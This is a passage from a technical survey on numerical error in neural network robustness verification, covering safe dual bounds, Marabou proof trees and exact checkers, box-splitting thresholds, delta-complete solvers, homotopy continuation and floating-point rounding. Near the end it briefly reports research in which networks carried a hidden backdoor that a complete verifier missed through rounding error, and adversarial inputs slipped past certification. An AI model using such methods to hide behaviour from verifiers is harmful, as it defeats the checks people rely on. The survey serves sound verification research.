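⟨C, X⟩ = b·y + ⟨S, X⟩, where S = C − Σ yᵢAᵢ.

If S is also positive semidefinite, ⟨S, X⟩ cannot be negative and b·y is a valid lower bound. An approximate solver often returns a y for which S narrowly fails this test, with a smallest eigenvalue of −λ for some small λ > 0. Adding λ to every diagonal entry of S makes it positive semidefinite, so ⟨S, X⟩ is at least −λ times the trace of X (the sum of its diagonal entries). If the trace never exceeds T, then

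minimum margin ≥ b·y − λT.

The diagonal of X contains 1 and the square of each unknown. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, T is 785, so an eigenvalue of −0.000001 lowers the bound by 0.000785, almost the same as in the linear program. The reduction is much larger when the relaxation includes hidden neurons, because adding 500 neurons with outputs of up to 10 raises T by 500 × 100, to 50,785. Every case in the table has a reported bound of 0.0005 and residuals, or a negative eigenvalue, of size 0.000001.

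| Relaxation | Unknowns and their ranges | Largest correction | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 784 pixels, 0 to 1 | 0.000784 | −0.000284 |
| Linear | 784 pixel changes, −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.0000784 | 0.0004216 |
| Linear | 784 pixels, 0 to 1, and 500 neurons, 0 to 10 | 0.005784 | −0.005284 |
| Semidefinite | 784 pixels, 0 to 1 | 0.000785 | −0.000285 |
| Semidefinite | 784 pixels, 0 to 1, and 500 neurons, 0 to 10 | 0.050785 | −0.050285 |

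To keep the certificate in the last row, the solver would have to bring the negative eigenvalue to within about 10⁻⁸ of zero. Single precision cannot reliably resolve a number that small if the entries of S are around 1. The verifier can reduce the penalty by adding different amounts to different diagonal entries, with smaller amounts for neurons that have wide ranges, as long as the resulting matrix is positive semidefinite.

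This matters most for first-order methods, which improve y through many steps that each take little computation, and which scale to larger networks than the classical solvers. They seldom stop at a y for which S passes the test exactly. However, they can maximise b·y − λT instead of b·y, recomputing λ at each step. Every step then yields a valid bound, and the method can stop as soon as a bound is positive.

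An ordinary eigenvalue routine only approximates λ, so a rigorous bound also has to account for the routine's error. In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil show how to obtain such bounds by postprocessing a solver's output, which often takes little computing time compared with the solving itself. Jansson distributes a software package for this, VSDP, and describes safety as coming "almost for free" in many cases, referring to computing time. The postprocessing also loosens the bound, and for a borderline instance this loss decides whether certification succeeds.

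Keil and Jansson (2006) report that rigorous bounds for linear programs take more computation as a problem gets closer to infeasibility. A verifier creates this situation when it adds the constraint "some other class scores at least as high" and the margin is small, because the program is then only just infeasible. Minimising the margin without that constraint avoids this.

### A proof for the whole search

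A safe dual bound covers one linear or semidefinite program. A complete verifier may solve thousands of them, and its certificate has to show both that each part is safe and that the parts cover the whole region. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) explain, for optimisation in general, that a single vector is enough to prove a linear program infeasible, but a mixed-integer program may have no short certificate. Its certificate could be an entire branch-and-bound tree or a list of derived constraints. VIPR is a common certificate file format for exact mixed-integer solvers, and *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) shows how to record two further kinds of solver reasoning in it.

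The neural network verifier Marabou produces a certificate of this kind. It combines the simplex method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, with splits on the phases of ReLUs. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended it to save a proof tree as it searches. Each internal node records a split, and each leaf contains a Farkas vector, which shows that the linear constraints there contradict each other. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever linear constraints have no solution.

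Their example is a network with two neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [2, 3] and [−1, 1]. The first neuron receives s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs z₁, the second receives s₂ = −2z₁ and outputs z₂, and the question is whether z₂ can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three leaves:

- **First neuron inactive.** This requires s₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- **First neuron active, second inactive.** The output is 0, which is below 0.25.
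- **Both neurons active.** Multiplying the equations by the entries of the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) and adding them gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − s₂ = 0. With x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and s₂ ≥ 0, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0.

Checking the third leaf takes a few multiplications and additions, and the checker does not need to know how Marabou found the vector.

A Farkas vector is a dual vector for a program without an objective, so it does not have to be exact either. If rounding changes its first entry from −2 to −1.99, the combined equation becomes −1.99x₁ + 1.99x₂ − 0.01s₁ − s₂ = 0. The left side is still at most −1.99, so the contradiction remains. In a robustness query, if the vector is scaled so that the margin has a coefficient of 1, the distance between the left side's upper bound and zero equals the lower bound on the margin at that leaf. A leaf with a margin bound of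 2 tolerates large errors in the vector, but a leaf with a bound of 10⁻⁷ may not.

Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a search. Storing a proof of every step would use too much memory, so it keeps one vector for each current lower and upper bound and updates the vectors as the bounds change. Some tightenings rely on the ReLU and do not follow from a linear combination. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The proof records these tightenings as lemmas, and the checker accepts only rules from an agreed list.

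### Leaves that fail the check

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and the resulting proofs together had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected the vectors at 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. But those leaves were spread across 16 queries, so about 14% of the UNSAT results initially lacked a complete proof.

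If a vector is rejected, either the leaf contains a real solution and Marabou was wrong to discard it, or the leaf is infeasible and only the vector is wrong. To find out which, Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses sound arithmetic. It showed that every leaf was infeasible, in under 20 seconds each, so numerical error had invalidated only the vectors, and all 113 answers were correct.

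Solvers of this type are far too slow to verify whole networks. Jia and Rinard noted that such solvers can in principle reason exactly about real numbers, but that those deployed for neural networks all used floating-point arithmetic for speed. A leaf is much easier to solve because many ReLUs already have fixed phases. Using a fast verifier for the search and an exact solver for the few leaves that fail is probably the most practical way to recover a certificate lost to numerical error. If the exact solver also produces a proof, the verifier can insert it into the tree in place of the bad vector.

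When no exact solver is available, or when it runs out of time, the tree has an unproved leaf. The rest of the tree still proves that any counterexample must lie in that leaf, so the verifier can split the leaf further or search it for an attack, but the answer for the whole query has to be "unknown". On a borderline instance, the leaf with the smallest margin is the most likely both to fail the check and to contain a counterexample.

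Producing proofs slowed Marabou by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. The experiments ran with several of Marabou's bound-tightening components switched off because the proof mechanism did not yet support them, so the full slowdown from using proofs may be larger. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes proof production as still limited to a subset of the tool's features. In the 2022 experiments, preprocessing ran before proof production, so an error in preprocessing would not show up in the proof.

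### Checkers in exact arithmetic

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. It avoids division and does far less than the verifier, so there is less room for error, but it could still accept a leaf whose contradiction is smaller than the checker's rounding error. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra computes with real numbers to arbitrary precision. The paper also uses Imandra to prove that if the new checker accepts a tree, the query at the root has no solution.

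The checker starts at the root and updates the bounds at each split. It accepts a tree only if

- every split is either on a ReLU that appears in the query or on a single unknown, which must lie on one side or the other of a stated value;
- both branches of every split pass the check; and
- the vector at every leaf, combined with the bounds in force there, gives a number strictly below zero.

The checker has no tolerance, so it would accept a leaf with a value of −10⁻³⁰ and reject one with a value of exactly 0. When it rejects a tree, it can identify the part that failed, which a verifier needs to repair the proof. The full Marabou format includes lemmas about ReLU bounds, but the proofs in this evaluation contained none because Desmartin and colleagues had disabled the optimisations that produce them.

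They ran the checker on two sets of queries, one for a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one for a robot controller with 32. Both checkers accepted all 276 proofs from the first set and all 180 from the second. The average times per query were:

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, solving the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
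| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Exact checking took four to five times as long as finding the answer, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the floating-point check. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from data structures they chose to make the checker easier to prove correct. They also left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more, so the results provide little evidence about large proofs. No proof failed, so the experiment does not show how often the exact checker would catch an error that the C++ one misses.

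The theorem applies to the query that the checker receives, which consists of equations, ReLU constraints and initial bounds. Marabou derives many of those bounds by propagating the input ranges through the network. If rounding made one of them slightly too tight, neither the checker nor an exact solver could detect the error. Catching such an error would require a rigorous check of the initial bounds.

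### The size of proofs

Exact checking is practical only if the proofs stay small, and recent research has focused on keeping them small. The size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Isac, Refaeli and colleagues also write in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that the proofs are extremely large, which limits their use.

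Another way to get a smaller tree is to let the verifier learn from its own proofs. Isac and colleagues suggested this in 2022, and *PICID* (2025) develops it as proof-driven clause learning. A Farkas vector shows which constraints caused a contradiction, so the verifier can derive a rule that excludes other combinations of neuron phases that lead to the same contradiction, without examining each one. Numerical error has wider consequences here, because a rule learned from an invalid vector could exclude a part of the region that contains a real counterexample. The verifier can guard against this by checking each vector rigorously before learning from it. It would then learn least from leaves with very small margins, so the method would help least on borderline instances, which tend to need the most splits.

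## Stopping thresholds in search: smallest box, δ and root-finding

A verifier can avoid linear programs by splitting the input region into small boxes and bounding the margin on each with interval arithmetic. It then needs a rule for when to stop splitting. If it stops too early, it misses a certificate even though every bound it computed was valid. Numerical equation solvers also have stopping thresholds, and some of those can also produce false certificates.

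### Cutting the region into boxes

Take a single input x between 0 and 1, and suppose the margin is

μ(x) = (x − 1/2)² + 0.0001.

The minimum margin is 0.0001, at x = 1/2, so the network is robust. Suppose the verifier evaluates the margin in its expanded form, x² − x + 1/4 + 0.0001. On a box from a to a + w, x² is at least a² and −x is at least −(a + w). Interval arithmetic adds these two minima, although no single x attains both, and gets the lower bound

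a² − (a + w) + 1/4 + 0.0001 = (a − 1/2)² − w + 0.0001.

This is the true margin at the left end of the box, minus w.

With 1,000 boxes of width 0.001, the bound is positive only for boxes that start more than 0.03 away from 1/2. The 61 boxes that start between 0.470 and 0.530 stay undecided, so the verifier can't complete the proof. With 20,000 boxes of width 0.00005, the bound is at least 0.00005 on every box, so the verifier completes the proof.

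Most of those 20,000 boxes are unnecessary, because wide boxes are enough far from 1/2. An adaptive verifier starts with the whole region and halves only the boxes it cannot prove. The table shows its results on this example when it stops splitting boxes whose width is at or below a threshold.

| Threshold | Width of the narrowest boxes | Boxes evaluated | Boxes left undecided | Share of the region undecided |
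|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0078 | 89 | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001 | 0.00098 | 287 | 61 | 6% |
| 0.0002 | 0.00012 | 769 | 77 | 0.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 923 | 0 | 0 |

The finished proof consists of 462 boxes. Lowering the threshold from 0.001 to 0.0001 roughly triples the work and changes the result from "unknown" to certified. The number of undecided boxes rises until just before the proof succeeds, so having many left does not mean the verifier is far from a proof. Thresholds below 0.0001 add no work here, because the verifier never needs a narrower box.

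The right threshold depends on the quality of the bounds as well as the margin. If the verifier evaluates (x − 1/2)² + 0.0001 as written, it can use zero as a lower bound for the square and prove the whole region without splitting it. If it keeps the expanded form but bounds the margin using its value at the centre of each box and the range of its slope, the error shrinks with w² instead of w, and 100 boxes of width 0.01 are enough. A developer who sees undecided boxes can therefore tighten the bounds instead of lowering the threshold.

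Lowering the threshold becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A uniform grid of width 0.001 has 1,000 boxes for one input and 10¹⁵ for five. Adaptive splitting avoids most of them, but the number of small boxes around the worst-case point still grows with each added input. This is one reason verifiers for image classifiers usually split on neurons, and why smallest-box settings matter mainly for networks with few inputs, such as controllers.

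### What a verifier reports at the smallest box

When a box reaches the smallest permitted width without a proof, the verifier can report "unknown", report a possible counterexample, or drop the box. Dropping it is unsound, because the box may contain a real counterexample.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) present JET, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and answers "unknown" when it finds no counterexample but leaves some boxes undecided. JET takes a box of inputs and uses the network's equations, forwards and backwards, to remove parts that cannot contain a counterexample. If anything remains, it runs the midpoint of the box through the network and returns SAT if it finds a violation. Otherwise, if the box is wider than 10⁻⁶, JET halves its widest side; if not, JET adds the box to a list of unknown boxes.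 JET returns UNSAT only if that list is empty when the search ends. If the answer is "unknown", Tsao and Talbot advise lowering the threshold and running the search again.

The threshold can also make the search miss a counterexample. Suppose the margin is (x − 0.3)² − 10⁻⁸, which is negative only within 0.0001 of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.001, halving stops at a width of 0.00098, before any tested midpoint falls in that interval. One more halving puts a midpoint at 0.30005, which is a valid counterexample. In both cases, the coarser setting leaves the search without an answer rather than giving a wrong one.

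In Tsao and Talbot's experiments, the time limit mattered more than the threshold. They ran JET for up to five minutes on each of nine small test problems from the 2025 verification competition. It found counterexamples for two and timed out on the other seven, so the 10⁻⁶ threshold never caused an "unknown" result. An input with a range of width 1 must be halved 20 times to get below 10⁻⁶, so with ten such inputs, reaching the smallest boxes takes 200 successive splits.

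### δ-complete solvers

The third option, reporting a possible counterexample, has a precise theory behind it. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, studied solvers for formulas that contain functions such as sine and exponentials. No algorithm can decide for every formula containing sine whether it has a solution, so Gao and colleagues defined an easier problem that numerical methods can solve correctly.

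They write a formula as a claim that some point in a bounded region makes certain functions equal to zero. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 fits this form with an extra unknown v ≥ 0 and the equation g(x) − v = 0. For a positive number δ, the δ-weakening of the formula replaces each equation f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ. A δ-complete procedure must return one of two answers:

- "unsat", if the original formula has no solution
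- "δ-sat", if the δ-weakening has a solution

At least one of these is true of every formula. If both are true, the procedure may return either.

Gao and colleagues proved that such a procedure exists for every δ > 0 and every set of functions that a computer can approximate as closely as desired. For a single equation f(x) = 0, the proof goes as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the region, fine enough that f differs by less than δ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point.
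2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is below 5δ/8. The weakened formula has a solution, and "δ-sat" is correct.
4. If no computed value is that small, the true values on the grid are all at least 3δ/8 in size. Between grid points f is then still at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 away from zero, so "unsat" is correct.

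The grid can be enormous, but it is finite. Under mild assumptions, the problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and sines. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

In the example, the robustness query is whether some x between 0 and 1 has μ(x) ≤ 0, and the δ-weakening is whether some x has μ(x) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.001, every x within 0.03 of 1/2 satisfies the weakened query, so "δ-sat" is a correct answer. "Unsat" is also correct, because no x satisfies the original query. The solver may return either answer, depending on how it computes its bounds.

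"δ-sat" means only that the minimum margin is at most δ, which holds for a robust input with a minimum margin of 0.0001 as well as for an input with a minimum margin of −10. Replay may confirm a counterexample in the second case. In the first, it shows only that the reported point is not a counterexample (at x = 0.48, for instance, the margin is 0.0005). If δ is below the minimum margin, the weakened query has no solution and "unsat" is the only permitted answer. A δ-complete solver with δ = 0.00005 must therefore certify the example if it has enough time. In this sense, the solver is complete for every problem whose minimum margin exceeds δ, and it is sound at any δ.

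This guarantee assumes that the formula states the margin as one nested expression. If the formula instead has a separate equation for each neuron, δ weakens each equation. Later layers can amplify the resulting errors, so the solver might return "δ-sat" for an input with a comfortable margin.

Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-sat" result is useful in its own right, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. The argument works when δ corresponds to a real disturbance, such as the rounding error of the deployed program. It is weaker when δ applies to a classifier's scores, because their scale is arbitrary and the robustness query already includes the perturbation the user cares about.

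### From δ to a smallest box

Practical solvers replace the grid with a branch-and-prune search much like JET's. The search discards parts of a box that cannot contain a solution, halves what is left, and returns "δ-sat" as soon as a surviving box is narrower than the smallest permitted width. Gao and colleagues proved that for every δ, some choice of this width makes the search δ-complete, provided that the pruning step never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and keeps a box only if interval arithmetic cannot rule out a solution in it. If the second condition fails, the search can discard a counterexample and return a false "unsat".

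In the example, a box width of 0.001 corresponds to δ = 0.001. The boxes that interval arithmetic leaves undecided start within 0.03 of 1/2, and the points that satisfy the weakened query lie in the same interval. In general, steeper functions require smaller boxes for the same δ.

*dReal* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) presents an open-source solver that implements this framework. According to dReal's website, the default δ is 0.001, which the user can change with "--precision". An "unsat" answer is exact whatever the setting. The solver can also write out a proof, which a separate program checks for "unsat" answers, but the check may not terminate, so it needs a time limit. A user who keeps the default δ may miss certificates for inputs with minimum margins up to 0.001, and the only sign is a "δ-sat" answer that looks like a counterexample.

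### Margins that vanish at a known point

In control engineering, the quantity that a verifier must prove positive can be exactly zero at one point, so no δ is small enough for the proof to succeed. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles at an equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright. With the equilibrium at x = 0, a Lyapunov function V behaves like energy: it is zero at x = 0, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. Researchers train neural networks to serve as V and then check these conditions with dReal.

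At the equilibrium, V and its rate of change are both zero, so the origin satisfies the weakened violation for every δ > 0, as *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out. Smaller boxes do not help either. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains that the solver cannot certify the conditions near the origin because the intervals computed for them there always contain zero.

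The usual remedy is to leave out a small ball around the equilibrium. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, ask dReal for a state x with

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ρ², and either V(x) ≤ 0 or a rate of change of V that is at least 0,

where ρ is the radius of the excluded ball. If dReal answers "unsat", the conditions hold everywhere in the region outside the ball. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) excludes a ball for the same purpose, to avoid numerical instabilities in dReal.

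The ball excluded around the origin has to be large enough for the chosen δ. If V(x) = x², the weakened condition V(x) ≤ δ holds for every x within √δ of the origin. At dReal's default of δ = 0.001, that distance is 0.032, so excluding a ball of radius 0.01 would leave a ring of false counterexamples around it. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the distance is 0.0032, and the same ball covers all of these points. Chang and colleagues therefore choose δ much smaller than ρ², where ρ is the ball's radius.

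*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) lists settings from earlier work. FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that constructs Lyapunov functions and similar certificates, used δ = 10⁻⁵ and a ball of radius 0.01. A method based on reinforcement learning used e⁻¹² for δ and e⁻³ for the ball, or about 0.000006 and 0.05 if e is the base of natural logarithms. Both values of δ are far below dReal's default.

False counterexamples did little harm in Chang and colleagues' method, because the training loop adds each reported counterexample to the training data for V, and a false one is just an extra data point. Only the final "unsat" counts as a proof. They also argue that disturbances inside a ball this small are physically insignificant. But a proof outside the ball does not show that the system settles at the equilibrium, since the system might keep moving within the ball.

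A separate local argument can fill that gap. Close to the equilibrium the system behaves almost like a linear one, so a quadratic function of the state can serve as V. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* uses this linearisation to prove stability in a neighbourhood of the origin, and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* does the same inside its excluded ball. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) instead uses sound and complete solvers for polynomial arithmetic. These rule out the false counterexamples of δ-complete methods but restrict the functions that a formula may contain.

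Cao and colleagues object to excluding a ball at all, because it changes the statement to suit the solver. Their benchmark of 105 problems restores the exact conditions. Their system treats "δ-sat" as inconclusive and has a language model try to prove the unchanged condition in Lean, a proof assistant that checks exact mathematical proofs. The full system verified certificates for 81 of the problems. Solvers alone left 22 of those 81 certificates unresolved.

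Those 22 include timeouts as well as "δ-sat" answers, so they do not show how many proofs δ alone prevented. In the case Cao and colleagues work through, the Lean proof shows that the quantity in question is at least 0.3, far above any usual δ. The solvers failed for reasons other than δ. dReal needs finite bounds on every variable, which the problem lacked, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds.

A robustness verifier cannot exclude a ball around the worst input, because that input's location is not known in advance and excluding any part of the region would leave the certificate incomplete. It can still use the local argument, however. In a very small box, every ReLU may have a fixed phase, in which case the verifier can compute the minimum margin directly instead of splitting further.

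### Finding every point where the boundary might be closest

For some networks, a verifier can compute the exact robustness radius by solving equations. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) does this for networks that use a power such as t² or t³ in place of the ReLU, so every score is a polynomial in the inputs. The radius is the straight-line distance from the input x₀ to the nearest point where the correct class ties with another. If the radius exceeds ε, the input is robust.

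For a competing class k, let g(x) = f_k(x) − f_y(x), so that the boundary is the set where g(x) = 0. At the nearest boundary point, the line from x₀ meets the boundary at a right angle. The point therefore satisfies

x − x₀ + λ∇g(x) = 0 and g(x) = 0,

where ∇g is the vector of slopes of g and λ is an extra unknown. With n inputs, this is a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Its solutions, the critical points, include the nearest boundary point but usually many others too. The algorithm has to find all of them to know which is nearest:

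1. Choose a simpler system whose solutions are known, and blend it gradually into the real one as a parameter t goes from 0 to 1. A random complex factor in the blend keeps the solution paths from colliding, with probability one.
2. Follow each known solution as t increases. At every step, predict the next position from the direction of the path, then correct it with Newton's method. If the correction fails, try a smaller step.
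3. At t = 1, keep the solutions that are real and compute their distances from x₀.
4. Repeat for every competing class and take the smallest distance as the radius.

This is homotopy continuation. Alexandr and colleagues describe it as complete, because in theory it finds every isolated solution.

The number of solutions determines how many paths the algorithm must follow. For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h neurons and activation tᵈ, Alexandr and colleagues prove that it is

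d × (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹), where m is the smaller of n and h,

for all but exceptional weights and inputs. With eight inputs and ten hidden neurons, that gives 16 solutions for squares and 765 for cubes. Their program took about 0.03 seconds per input on such networks with squares and 4.5 seconds with cubes, and it found a counterexample in every one of the 80 test cases built to contain one. Depth increases the number much faster. For a second hidden layer of at least eight neurons, their formula for deep networks gives about 21.6 million solutions with cubes.

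Most of these solutions are complex and don't correspond to any actual input. In very wide networks with random weights, a single input and cubic activations, an average of 1.34 of the 3 solutions are real. The algorithm must still follow every path because it can't determine in advance which ones end at real points.

### The test for a real solution

Path tracking uses complex floating-point numbers, so even a real solution usually ends with a small imaginary part. The program counts a solution as real if its imaginary part is below a tolerance. If the tolerance is too loose, the program may accept a complex solution that does not correspond to a boundary point. A spurious point close to x₀ makes the radius too small, and the verifier misses a certificate. If the tolerance is too tight, the program may discard the true nearest point. The computed radius is then too large, and the verifier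 may issue a false certificate.

This matters most when several critical points nearly coincide, because tiny errors in the equations then move the solutions a long way. Suppose there are two inputs, the boundary is x₂ = x₁², and x₀ = (0, 1/2). The nearest boundary point is (0, 0), at a distance of 1/2. Substituting x₂ = x₁² into the squared distance and setting its slope to zero gives 4x₁³ = 0, so all three critical points coincide at x₁ = 0. If numerical error changes the equation to 4x₁³ = 10⁻¹⁶i, where i is the imaginary unit, the three solutions have imaginary parts of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ accepts all three, and the computed distance is still almost exactly 1/2, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ rejects them all.

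In the published algorithm, the radius starts at infinity and falls only when the program finds a real solution. If the program rejects all three solutions and there is no other competing class, the radius stays infinite and the algorithm certifies the input for every ε. Exact coincidences like this are rare, and the software that Alexandr and colleagues use has special routines for the end of a path. A program could also guard against this by returning "unknown" whenever it rejects a solution with a small but not negligible imaginary part.

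### Lost paths

Losing a path has the same effect as rejecting a real solution. If the path led to the nearest boundary point, the algorithm reports the distance to the second nearest, which is too large. For example, if the nearest point is at distance 0.4 and the next is at 0.7, the algorithm certifies a radius of 0.5 even though an adversarial input exists at just over 0.4. Losing any other path doesn't change the answer, so the error can easily go unnoticed.

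Alexandr and colleagues counted critical points for a simplified form of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. With four input variables, a general polynomial boundary of the same degree would have 45 critical points, but one of their attention models has only 17. If a program starts 45 paths, the other 28 diverge to infinity. They report that such diverging paths cause numerical instability and make the program lose valid solutions.

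They avoided the problem by starting from one solution known by construction. The program changes the weights and the input along a closed loop, follows the solution around, and often arrives at a different solution of the same equations. It repeats this with new loops until new solutions stop appearing. This heuristic stopping rule gave stable counts in their experiments, but a verifier that relied on it could stop before finding every solution.

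For networks with one hidden layer, the formula can be used to check whether the program found every solution. If the formula predicts 765 solutions and the program finds 764, either a path is missing or the weights or the input are exceptional, and in both cases the verifier should return "unknown". Each real solution found is still a point on the boundary, so it gives an upper limit on the radius even if the list is incomplete.

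### Bisection that errs on the safe side

A root-finding tolerance need not threaten soundness if the direction of the error is known. Bisection makes the direction easy to track. To find the largest radius that passes some test, it starts with an interval whose lower end passes and whose upper end fails, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the result changes. After each step, the lower end is a radius that passed.

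Suppose the true radius is 2 and the search starts with the interval from 0.1 to 10. After five steps, the interval runs from 1.956 to 2.266. If the program returns the lower end, it understates the radius by 0.044. If it returns the midpoint, 2.111, it certifies a radius at which the classifier is not robust. More steps shrink both errors, but only the lower end is sure not to exceed the true radius.

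*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a filter that flags unsafe combinations of text and images. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input with random noise added, and the decision depends on the share of copies that the filter flags. The certificate shows that this share stays above a threshold τ for every image change up to radius r, combined with a limited number of changes to the text.

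Finding the largest such r takes two nested bisections. For a given r, the inner bisection solves F(t, r) = p for a cutoff t, where p is a lower confidence bound on the share of the original input's copies that are flagged. The exact solution t* describes the filter that an attack would hurt most among all those consistent with p. V(t*, r) is the share of copies that this filter would still flag after the attack. The outer bisection searches for the largest r at which V(t*, r) is above τ.

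Because F and V both rise with t, Delattre and colleagues use the lower end of the inner interval, t_L, which is at most t*. V(t_L, r) is then at most V(t*, r), so if the approximate value is above τ, the exact one is too. The test may reject a safe radius, but it cannot accept an unsafe one. The outer bisection also returns its lower end. A coarse tolerance in either search therefore makes the certified radius smaller but still valid, as long as rounding in F and V does not change the result of a comparison.

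They also give the number of steps needed for a desired accuracy. Each step halves the interval, so a starting interval of length L has length L/2ᵏ after k steps. Their formula, k ≥ log₂(L/(2 × tolerance)), suits a program that returns the midpoint, which is at most half the interval away from the true value. A program that returns the lower end can be off by the whole interval, so it needs one more step, or 14 instead of 13 for radii between 0.1 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.001. They bound the total shortfall by the outer tolerance alone, but the inner search also rejects some safe radii, so the shortfall can slightly exceed this bound.

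High accuracy takes little time in this setting. The default method needs about 500 seconds per input, almost all of it for running the filter on 10,000 noisy copies, and the certificate calculations add less than one second. Random sampling also limits the guarantee at any tolerance, because the confidence bound p is allowed a 1% probability of being wrong.

A search with an ordinary verifier can use the same rule to find the largest radius the verifier can certify, if it treats "unknown" as a failed test and returns the last radius proved. The search ends on borderline instances because the minimum margin approaches zero as the tested radius approaches the true one. If the minimum margin falls by 2 per unit of radius and the verifier's tolerances prevent it from proving margins below 0.001, the search can't get closer than about 0.0005 to the true radius, however many steps it takes.

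## Rounding error and the choice of number format

A user can tighten a solver's tolerance or reduce the minimum box size, but rounding error depends on the number format. This error affects both the verifier and the network it certifies.

### How computers round

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent. When the exact result of an operation needs more digits than the format has, the computer normally rounds it to the nearest number the format can store. The relative error of one operation is then at most u, the unit roundoff, which is 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) in half precision, 2⁻²⁴ (6 × 10⁻⁸) in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ (1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) in double precision. This limit does not hold for results that are too large, which overflow to infinity, or too small, which underflow and lose digits or become zero.

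Rounding in a single operation can make an increasing function decrease. In exact arithmetic, x/(|x| + 1) always rises with x. It can replace the S-shaped sigmoid functions that some networks use, and it takes less computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives two inputs, 15 and about 15.00000286, for which single precision returns 0.9375 and 0.93749994, so the function falls. This happens because the second denominator, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two storable numbers, and the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. A verifier that assumes the function always rises would take its value at the larger input as the maximum over this range, and would slightly underestimate the true maximum.

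The order in which a program adds numbers also affects the result. In single precision, adding 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right gives the exact answer, 16,777,218. If the program starts with the large number, adding the first 1 should give 16,777,217, which single precision cannot store, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216. The same happens with the second 1, so the total stays at 16,777,216. On parallel hardware, the order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once.

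Directed rounding lets a program choose whether to round up or down. In 32-bit floating point, a program can round 16,777,216 + 1 down to 16,777,216 and up to 16,777,218, and the exact sum must lie between them. Interval arithmetic rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every step, so its final interval always contains the exact result.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

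Directed rounding and exact fractions both prevent rounding errors in the verifier from invalidating a lower bound on the margin. They do not address rounding errors in the network's execution, so a correct proof about the mathematical function may not hold for the deployed classifier. An exact proof checker does not solve this problem, because it also checks a statement about the mathematical function.

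The sum above shows why directed rounding is not enough either. A verifier that adds 1 + 1 first does not round, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A deployed program that starts with the large number gets 16,777,216, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues use this example to prove that interval arithmetic can fail to cover the outputs of a deployed network. It covers them if the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations as the deployed program. They also show that no simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, always finds the lowest possible sum, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

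Researchers had already exploited rounding in both the verifier's computation and the network's execution. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks with a hidden malicious behaviour, or backdoor, that a complete verifier missed because of numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Jia and Rinard exploited rounding in the network's execution. They searched for inputs with barely positive minimum margins and found adversarial images for inputs that complete verifiers had certified. Szász and colleagues point out that this attack works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

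### Networks that behave differently on different machines

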